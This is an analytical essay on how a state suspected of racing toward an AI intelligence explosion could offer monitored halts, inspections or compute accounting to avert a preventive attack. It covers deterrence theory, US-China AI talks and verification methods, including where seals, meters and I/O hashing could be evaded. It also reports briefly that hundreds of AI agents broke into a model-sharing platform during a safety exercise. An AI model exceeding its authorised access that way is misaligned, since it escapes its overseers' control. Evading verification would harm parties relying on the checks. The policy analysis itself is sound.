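# Monitored halts and emergency inspections as ways out of a crisis over runaway AI

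## The crisis, the offer and where governments stand

If a rival suspects a state of racing toward runaway artificial intelligence (AI), the state could offer a monitored halt, an emergency inspection or an account of its computing power. Researchers call the feared event an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems with little human work. The offers matter because a rival that believes such an explosion has begun may consider stopping it by force.

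In a hypothetical crisis, analysts in one capital intercept messages from engineers at a foreign laboratory, who write that their newest model now plans and runs most of the experiments for its successor, and that three months of work took three weeks. Satellite thermal images suggest that two of the laboratory's data centers are running at full load. The laboratory has also stopped selling access to outside customers. Each fact has an innocent explanation (a company close to a product launch would also fill its data centers, and its engineers might boast), but the intelligence chief considers them together and warns that the rival could be weeks away from a lead that nobody can close. The state that fears its rival is the accuser, and the state under suspicion is the accused.

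The accuser's leaders now have days or weeks to choose a response. If they wait and the warning is right, they may lose the chance to act. They can race by putting their own laboratories to the same work, probably with less safety testing, but that would give the accused state reason to fear them in turn. Sabotage, which some strategists propose as a standing deterrent, might delay the work, though nobody could predict for how long. An open attack on data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Talks would do the least damage but are the easiest to abuse, because an accused state that really is racing would want to prolong them.

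Talks are more useful when the accused can offer proof. If it can show within days that the work has stopped or never began, both sides have an off-ramp, a way to leave the crisis without attack or surrender. In a monitored halt, the accused stops specified AI work and lets the accuser verify this throughout the halt. In an emergency inspection, the accused opens a suspect site within hours or days, outside any routine schedule. Compute accounting is a check that the accused has disclosed where all its AI chips are and that their use matches the work it has declared.

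### Training, running and improving a model

An AI model at issue here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, software gives the model huge quantities of text and other data, compares its predictions of what comes next with what actually does, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

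Inference means running a model without changing its weights. This includes answering customers and working as an "agent", which writes code or operates other software with little supervision. Reinforcement learning, though a form of training, also consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded. From the outside, a hall of chips that serves customers may look much like one that generates practice attempts.

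All of this takes compute, meaning both the specialized chips and the processing done on them. The chips sit by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, which need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. A model's weights, however, are a file, and a few storage drives can hold a copy. A state can therefore switch off a data center in front of witnesses far more easily than it can prove that it has kept no copy of a model elsewhere.

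A sudden lead is a danger because AI models could take over the research that improves them. At present people propose changes to a model, write the code, run experiments and read the results, and a laboratory can hire only so many people who do this well. Once a model can do the work, the laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. Their discoveries go into the next model, which is then better at research.

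Whether this loop runs away depends on how much each generation of models speeds up research and how much more research the next generation requires. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, but each new generation takes one and a half times as much research as the last. If the first step takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third a little under seven. Each step is a quarter shorter than the one before, so mathematically any number of them fits into four years (12 months divided by 1 − 0.75). Physical limits would intervene well before that, but the lead over a rival could be enormous by then. If each new generation instead takes two and a half times as much research as the last, the steps lengthen to fifteen months and then almost nineteen. Progress doesn't run away, though it is still faster than people alone would have managed.

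Tom Cunningham, an economist, led a paper on feedback loops of this sort in September 2026. Much of the doubt about a sudden jump is about the supply of chips. Experiments need compute as well as ideas, so a thousand AI copies sharing the same chips add much less than would be expected from their number. The offers concentrate on compute for the same reason. An accused state may also be able to show what its chips are doing, though it can hardly prove what its researchers know.

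### How near the feared event is

The most direct public evidence comes from the laboratories' own measurements. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, and an intelligence explosion would require at least that much.

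These two findings are more compatible than they may seem. If a model did 26 percent of a project instantly and the other 74 percent went on at the old speed, the whole project would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Doubling the speed would require half of the work to take no time. This estimate is crude because Claude presumably also speeds up work that it does not lead, and a share of the work is not necessarily a share of the hours. Still, it shows how a laboratory could hand a quarter of its research to a model without seeing an explosive speedup.

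I am somewhat suspicious of the 26 percent figure. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and deciding who or what "leads" is a matter of judgment when people and software work together. The trend has the same weakness, so I don't give it more weight than the figure itself.

A share that rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months could pass 50 percent before a government had agreed on what the rise meant. It could also stall, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

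On this evidence, no intelligence explosion was under way at Anthropic in the late summer of 2026. Outsiders must rely on the company's own account. Its staff already find it hard to measure whether one is happening, and a foreign intelligence service would have less information than they do.

Some people in the field want the means to slow AI development before the evidence is conclusive. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for tools to slow automated AI development, which implies that a decision to slow down would not be enough without a way to carry it out. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article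 from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most here, have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other of AI incidents through a "communication channel". The White House announced both measures after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The American name for the dialogue uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is now the Trump administration's term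 for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability, so an "SI incident" need not involve such a system.

Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a common threshold for passing those reports on. They would probably also need technical staff to handle them.

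This design is poorly suited to a suspected intelligence explosion. In the scenario above, a research program is going well, so the accused has no incident to report. The nearest match is accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research, a category that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA. Leaders could still use the channel to make and answer an accusation, which has some value when they have only days.

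The dialogue has a broader remit and an unusual setting. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first session within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods would help inspectors later, but exchanging them does not let either side see what happens in the other's laboratories.

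It is also uncertain who would conduct a more ambitious negotiation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the agencies that would have to run the talks, describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models but cannot regulate them, while the security agencies have power but less expertise. Beijing lacks a clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of such models. The briefing predicts a process of at least one to two years, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. Talks would reach AI self-improvement and loss of control, the subject of this crisis, only in the most optimistic case. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of US administration.

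Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than the statement Xi and President Biden made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also less firm, since VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Because the agreement concerns military uses of AI, a state could honor it in full and still set off an intelligence explosion in a civilian laboratory.

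Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and Interfax-Ukraine reports that he also promised not to let such control happen. He was milder about dealing with China bilaterally. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would refuse rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In the same few days he said that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that will find it hard to offer a halt while ahead, and will be quick to suspect a rival who seems to be catching up.

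Beijing talks about controlling AI but says little about how fast it should be developed. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording does not commit China to a slowdown, and China has a motive to avoid one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A halt on both sides would keep it behind the United States.

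As far as the published accounts show, none of these arrangements provides for verification, whether through site visits, declarations of chips or checks that work has stopped. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. An accused state that wanted to make one of the three offers today could announce it through the channel but would have to improvise the rest, perhaps as an interim deal, a short and roughly verified agreement meant to allow time to negotiate a better one.

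*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave 27 November 2026 as the date of the next US-China AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have published an account of the session by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' article relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, listed AI regulation among the expected topics.

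Relations had worsened by then. Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced US chips in third countries, and Beijing called the move "economic coercion", as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported. The dispute matters for compute accounting because a Chinese declaration of chips would also show American export-control officials where chips had got past their rules. Several suspensions in the trade truce expire on 10 January 2027, and the AI dialogue is part of the same trade talks.

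## What the offer must achieve to stop an attack

Even with the verification improvised, an offer from the accused could prevent an attack if six premises hold.

1. The offer comes before the accuser's chance to act closes. If it comes later, the accuser has either attacked already or lost the ability to, and proof of innocence no longer helps anyone.
2. The halt stops the activity that the accuser fears. A ban on training alone would leave thousands of agents free to go on designing the next model, because running them is inference. The accused could honor such a ban in full while the explosion continued.
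3. The accuser can observe compliance. Otherwise the offer is only a promise, and a state that was racing would promise the same.
4. Undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers that the accused has not disclosed to the verifier, is too small to carry on the feared work. If it is large enough, inspectors could stand in idle halls while the research went on elsewhere.
5. The accuser accepts the evidence. If its leaders distrust the inspectors or their methods, even sound technical work won't change the decision.
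6. The halt outlasts the crisis. If it lapses while the suspicion remains, the accuser faces the same choice again, perhaps with less time to make it.

If each of the six premises had a 90 percent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 percent. But the accuser needs only enough confidence to prefer waiting to attacking, and how much is enough depends on why it would attack.

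### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should nearly always leave both better off than fighting. Suppose, for example, that two states dispute something worth 100, that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker one 30, so both do better under any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could keep rational leaders from agreeing on such a division and found two convincing answers: private information and the inability to commit to future restraint.

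Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have a motive to misstate them to get a better deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russian estimate by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An accused state has both problems. Its denials are unconvincing because a guilty state would issue the same ones, and the records that could clear it if it is innocent (what its chips are running, how its models learn) are what a competitor would most like to steal. Inspection can reduce this cause of war if the accused state finds a way to show enough to clear itself without giving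 away the rest.

The commitment problem is harder to remove. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it can demand a better one. Suppose the stakes between accuser and accused are worth 100 over the long run, including 10 for the coming year. The accuser would have an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 50 to it, minus its losses from the war. After a year of AI progress, the accused's chance of winning would be 95 percent. The accused could concede everything at issue during that year, but afterwards it would have no reason to leave the accuser more than 5 percent of the remaining 90. Peace is therefore worth at most 14.5 to the accuser (10 plus 4.5), so it does better by fighting whenever its losses from the war would be less than 35.5.

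Nobody in this example is lying or misinformed. The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, and Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack. A flawless inspection might even make matters worse by confirming that the shift in power is coming. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, rates commitment as the greater of the two dangers. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, had already argued that scholars relied too heavily on explanations based on private information.

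Fearon saw one way out of the commitment problem: a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. A monitored halt is a limit of this kind, so it can suspend the commitment problem, which inspection alone cannot do. But the effect lasts only as long as the halt, and the accuser will want to know what happens when the chips are running again.

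In Fearon's model the accused grows stronger whatever it does. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied what they consider the more common case, in which a state grows stronger because it chooses to invest in arms. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival may miss it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

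A secret intelligence explosion fits this model fairly well, since someone has to decide to commit the chips. The accused state also has more reason for hope under this model than under Fearon's, because openness would clear a state that isn't racing and give a state tempted to race a reason not to start.

### How much suspicion justifies an attack

Suppose that the accuser would lose 100 if the accused succeeded, and 20 if it launched an attack that was certain to work. Its loss from attacking is 20 whether or not the accused is racing, while its expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the probability that the accused is racing. The accuser therefore attacks when it puts the chance of a secret race above 20 percent. An accuser that put the chance at 25 percent would attack a state it believed was probably innocent, and if its estimates were accurate, it would be wrong three times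 out of four.

The threshold moves with the accuser's circumstances:

| The accuser's situation | It attacks at once if it puts the chance of a secret race above |
| --- | --- |
| The attack is certain to work and brings no retaliation | 20% |
| The attack works only half the time | 40% |
| The attack is certain to work, but retaliation costs a further 30 | 50% |
| An inspection will settle the question, with a 50% chance that an attack is still possible afterwards | 33% |
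| The same inspection, with a 90% chance that an attack is still possible | 71% |
| The same inspection, with an attack certain to remain possible | No level: it waits for the result |

The threshold doubles because an attack that works half the time prevents only half of the expected loss. Sabotage that only delays a program also raises the threshold, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence would do more than slow AI progress in the long run. If the attack might fail and would also bring retaliation, the accuser in this example would have to be certain of guilt just to break even.

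*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, compares the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, more damaging war and a credible threat of retaliation both raise the threshold for a first strike. Nothing similar restrains the race in the model, because the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability, dominates its rival so completely that the rival cannot strike back. Fear of retaliation may therefore do more to restrain an accuser than an accused state that really is racing.

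The last three rows of the table show the effect of a closing window for attacking. If the accuser waits for inspectors and can still attack afterwards, it loses 20 if they find guilt and nothing if they find innocence. If the window has closed, it loses the full 100 when the accused is guilty. With a 50 percent chance that the window closes, the accuser loses an average of 60 by waiting when the accused is guilty, so it attacks at once if it puts the chance of guilt above 33 percent (20 divided by 60).

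Inspection and a halt therefore affect different parts of the accuser's decision. Inspection can lower the accuser's estimate of guilt, by an amount that depends on how reliable the inspectors' methods are. A halt preserves the accuser's option to attack later. If the chips stop on the first day, the accuser loses little by waiting, even if it still believes that the accused was racing. An accused state with only days to spare would do well to stop work first and negotiate the inspection afterwards. A halt helps less if the accuser suspects large undeclared data centers, because it would then believe that it was still running out of time to attack effectively.

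Real leaders would not have such precise figures. Burdette and Demelash's paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, concludes that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In the calculation above, these beliefs would increase the loss from waiting and shorten the time in which an attack could still succeed.

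### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that an accused state would volunteer proof unless the request came with a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that no great power would stand by while a rival built AI that could dominate it. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang, whose essay on losing control of AI drew attention this November, was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their paper describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

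The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead disables a threatening project before it succeeds, and the prospect of this is meant to deter rivals from trying. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage of training runs, then open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, with missile strikes on data centers near the top. It argues that states will behave this way by default. Its proposals for keeping the situation stable include agreeing on the steps of the ladder, building data centers far from cities, and finding ways to tell a dangerous project from one that only serves customers.

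In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that the threat is practical because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that give off too much heat to bury easily, and most laboratories have lax security. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, which is close to the intelligence explosion that the accuser fears.

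To sabotage a project in time, however, a state has to know that the project exists and how far along it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Chips and data centers are easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its US rivals. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence reporting to track, and may be spread over many laboratories. Spying on those laboratories would also raise tensions, because what a state learns about a rival's progress may help it catch up.

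Arnold fears that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing, and sabotage an innocent program. Arnold also fears that Washington might miss a new model design and act too late. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND, adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

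Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. David Abecassis, one of their critics, had suggested that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they say most projections give months to years. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be.

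Their point about red lines is persuasive, since states often avoid a danger without knowing exactly where it begins. Their reply on visibility is weaker. The problem may not be MAIM's fault, but a policy of sabotage still needs a trigger, and a foreign government could easily mistake heavy automation for a runaway loop. The best answer they give is for states to open their projects to verification. MAIM would then depend on the same openness as the accused's offer, with a penalty added for refusing it.

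### Would a threat produce offers or concealment?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and the prospect of losing a program to sabotage may be strong enough. They quote an objection from RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman: a state that halts its program to avoid sabotage gives up the same thing sabotage would take from it, so the threat may not change its mind. A temporary monitored halt weakens this objection, because the accused state keeps its chips and staff and loses only time.

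The threat also encourages secrecy. Arnold expects states to respond with counterespionage and disinformation that understates their progress. They could also harden their projects against hackers and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that an accuser would then have only missiles left to threaten with, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. But an innocent laboratory also has good reason to keep out foreign hackers, and its security would look much the same from outside as a hostile project's.

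*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. It would deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In the calculation above, resilience makes an attack less likely to work and so raises the threshold, at least for an accuser that isn't ready to move on to missiles.

How the accused responds probably depends on how much time it has. Over several years, a standing threat of sabotage gives it the motive and the opportunity to disperse its chips and bury some of them. In a crisis that lasts for days, it cannot hide a large data center that satellites have already found, so an offer looks more attractive. But if the accuser has relied on sabotage in the years before the crisis, the accused may already have an undeclared site ready, and an offer to halt the known ones would then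 be worth much less.

### Who would make which offer

The accuser can also learn from an offer about the state that makes it. That state could be innocent, guilty but ready to stop (perhaps because the accusation has made its leaders see how close they are to war), or guilty and playing for time. In all three cases, it would agree to talks while work continued and give foreign experts a tour of a site it had chosen, so the accuser learns little from either offer. The accuser learns little even from a promise to halt in three weeks if a stalling state needs only three weeks.

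*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state tries to show that it would not abuse a decisive advantage and its rival then chooses whether to attack. The paper considers several ways to make this signal costly. The state can accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word ("tying hands"), pay a cost upfront ("sunk costs"), or keep paying over time ("installment costs"). An idle data center is closest to an installment cost, because the accused loses money every day.

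Lost revenue is a poor test of guilt, though. An innocent cloud company might lose more than a secret military project would, and a state that expected to dominate the world could accept the loss. A useful offer has to take away something that a stalling state needs and other states can do without, most obviously time. An immediate halt at every known site, with checks from the first day and the accuser choosing where inspectors go next, would take away the days that a stalling state was trying to gain. Unless it had enough undeclared compute to carry on, a state would willingly make that offer only if it was innocent or ready to stop.

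The accuser can make the test better at separating real cooperation from stalling. *Hedging for Better Bets* models how rising powers reassure declining ones, and shows that limited containment short of war reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, which makes real cooperation easier to believe. An accuser might therefore keep its chip export controls in place during the halt and stay ready to act, so that a state that is only stalling would gain less from pretending to cooperate.

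Refusal is harder to interpret than acceptance, because an innocent state may also refuse. Iraq's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction was limited in the years before the 2003 invasion, yet Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out. He had reason to fear that they would record the locations of his conventional arms and that his enemies would use the information. A government that sees its AI laboratories as military assets could reason similarly. It would be more likely to accept if the checks revealed little beyond whether the chips were running.

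If a guilty state is ready to stop, admitting what it has done might still bring on the attack it wants to avoid. But it can agree to a halt without admitting anything, because an innocent state would stop the same machines on the same terms. The accuser doesn't have to find out whether the state is guilty before calling off the attack.

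## A monitored halt: what stops and how it is checked

The two sides first have to agree on what counts as stopping. The accused could switch off its AI data centers, or stop all training but keep serving customers with finished models. It could also stop only its largest training runs, or only forbid its models to do AI research. The more it keeps running, the more inspectors have to learn about what its chips are doing.

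| Halt | What the accuser gains | What the accused loses | What inspectors must observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full shutdown | No AI work of any kind at the known sites | All income and services from those sites, including government uses | That the chips have no power and stay where they are |
| No large training runs | No new model from a very large run | Its next generation of models | How much processing each job uses, added up across sites |
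| No training, inference allowed | No change to any model's weights at the known sites | All model development, though customers keep their service | That the chips run only finished, declared models |
| No automated AI research | An end to the feedback loop itself | Its models' help with research, and perhaps with ordinary programming | The content of what the models read and write |

Limits on large training runs are the most familiar of these ideas, because some laws already treat the size of a run as a rough measure of danger. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would block runs above a threshold, using licenses, a register of chips and caps built into the chips themselves. They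 acknowledge that parts of the system aren't ready to deploy, and that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated. A more basic flaw in a crisis over an intelligence explosion is that an automated research program can spend its compute on inference and on thousands of small experiments, none of which comes near the threshold.

Under all four halts, the accused keeps the models it already has, and after a shutdown it can load the weights again when the power returns. A ban that covers only training also lets the accused use those models to research a successor, which it could start training the day the ban ends.

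A strict training ban would still hamper that research, because most new ideas in machine learning need to be tested, usually by training something. But many of these tests are small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Other ideas can be shown to work only at large scale, and a ban at the known sites would hold those back.

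Banning automated research addresses the accuser's fear most directly but is the hardest of the four to check. Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including automatic filters on everything that goes into and comes out of the models. Many AI companies already filter for forbidden uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover all inference would be very difficult. The accused could instead let its chips run only models too weak to do research. But nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, so the two sides would need a list of approved models and some trust in the tests used to approve them.

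They would also have to say where ordinary programming ends and AI research begins, a question that Scher leaves open. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right about companies and academics, the threat of prosecution would not deter a government from running a secret program, because it controls its own police.

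### Declared work, undeclared work and six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, provides the most detailed framework for these checks. It divides the problem into work that a state has declared and work that it hasn't. For declared work, inspectors have to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the state claims and comply with the rule. For undeclared work, they have to account for the full capacity of the known data centers and make sure that no hidden ones exist.

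Suppose the accused declares that a hall of chips does nothing but run one finished model for customers. Inspectors would have to check that the hall's answers really come from that model, that the accused finished training it before the halt, that none of the hall's capacity is being used for anything else, and that there are no undeclared halls. A full shutdown removes most of this work. There would be no outputs to examine, and to account for the hall's capacity, inspectors would only need to confirm that the power is off. They would still have to search for hidden halls in the same way.

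Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and they think a full version of any one could be enough on its own. One layer is security features inside the chips, which would record what the chips run. Two more use equipment outside the chips: network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, including national technical means (satellites, signals interception and other monitoring that doesn't need the consent of the state observed).

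The layers are largely independent, so an operator who fooled the sensors would still have to keep its staff quiet. Baker and colleagues expect the three personnel layers to give some assurance with little preparation, but they think a determined state could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until research on them is much further along.

The framework was designed for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. The accuser in this crisis may be worried about the next three weeks, so there is less time to notice a discrepancy and less room for error in the accounts.

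### Checking a shutdown

In a sealed shutdown, the operator could first save its work and stop the machines. Technicians would then disconnect the power feeds to the chip halls, and inspectors would put tamper-evident seals on the switches, the backup generators and the doors. Meters on the incoming lines would show any return of power, and cameras would show anyone trying to move the chips.

Little of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the state let them in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and lists coarse power monitoring among those governments could deploy now, since data centers already meter their power supply. But nobody appears to have published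 a field test of a sealed shutdown at an AI data center, so the procedure as a whole is untried.

A power meter reading puts an upper limit on how much computing the chips can be doing. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips draws 100 megawatts at full load and 1 megawatt after the shutdown, for lighting, pumps and security. Even if all of that megawatt secretly went to the chips, it could run only about 1,000 of them. That is too few for a large training run but far more than many research experiments need, so the seals on the power feeds matter as well as the meter.

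Switching off the chips erases their working memory, so the accuser loses some evidence of what the chips were doing the day before. If the accuser also wants to know whether the accused had been racing, inspectors should seal the storage drives and activity logs before anyone switches off the machines.

### Keeping inference running under watch

Power readings are much less useful if the chips stay on. Ansari notes that inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Inspectors would need another way to tell training from inference.

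One physical difference between training and inference is how much the chips communicate. Training a large model spreads the work over many chips, which must keep exchanging updates to the weights, while inference mostly passes text in and out. A 10-gigabyte update takes a fortieth of a second over a fast link between racks, at 400 gigabytes per second. At 100 megabytes per second, roughly the speed of a good internet connection, it takes 100 seconds. At 100 kilobytes per second it takes almost 28 hours, so a run that needed a thousand such exchanges, one after another, would last more than three years.

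Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two simple ways to exploit this difference. Technicians could replace the fast cables between racks with slow ones, or inspectors could fit devices that confirm that traffic stays below a set rate. Clymer estimates that Google's text services need only about 20 kilobytes of input per second for each rack, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would leave them working, though video services would suffer. He thinks governments could put both measures securely in place with a year's lead time. Scher and Thiergart favor a similar design, in which fast links join perhaps 128 chips into a group that has only a slow connection to the outside. They expect it to need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

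Clymer found, however, that limiting communication between servers might not slow reinforcement learning much, and he is even less confident that it would work during an intelligence explosion. This is a serious weakness in this crisis, because laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. He therefore wants at least one stricter check as well: re-running samples of the output, wiping memory, or proving that declared work uses the machines' full capacity. With present algorithms, he thinks any one of these would probably hold back training for at least a year if it met his standard and AI did not rapidly speed up the search for workarounds.

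#### Taps and re-running

Re-running depends on a trustworthy record of what went in and out of the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway to produce one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). All data entering or leaving the data center passes through the gateway, which computes a hash of each batch. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered and can't be turned back into the original. The accuser receives only the hashes. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the accused an identical copy of the signal, so the accused can check that nothing else is leaving.

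The accused keeps the full records. Later the accuser picks hashes at random, and the accused must produce data that match them. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the site. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built filtering devices that run at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a hardware demonstration. Even a finished gateway would mainly stop the results of secret work from leaving the site, and would not directly show what the chips were doing.

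Matching hashes prove only that the records are genuine. To find out whether the declared model produced them, inspectors have to run it again on the same inputs, without taking the model away, since its weights are among the accused's most valuable secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes that the accused send the chosen records to a sealed computer room inside its own facility. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set repeats the calculation, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets produce it.

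If the accused cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the test. If the record is genuine but the calculation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya does not say how the two sides would investigate, which could be a problem if the accuser is ready to attack.

Such faults are likely because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change a word in a model's answer. But if inspectors tolerate small differences, data can leak out unnoticed. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst-case leak at about 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

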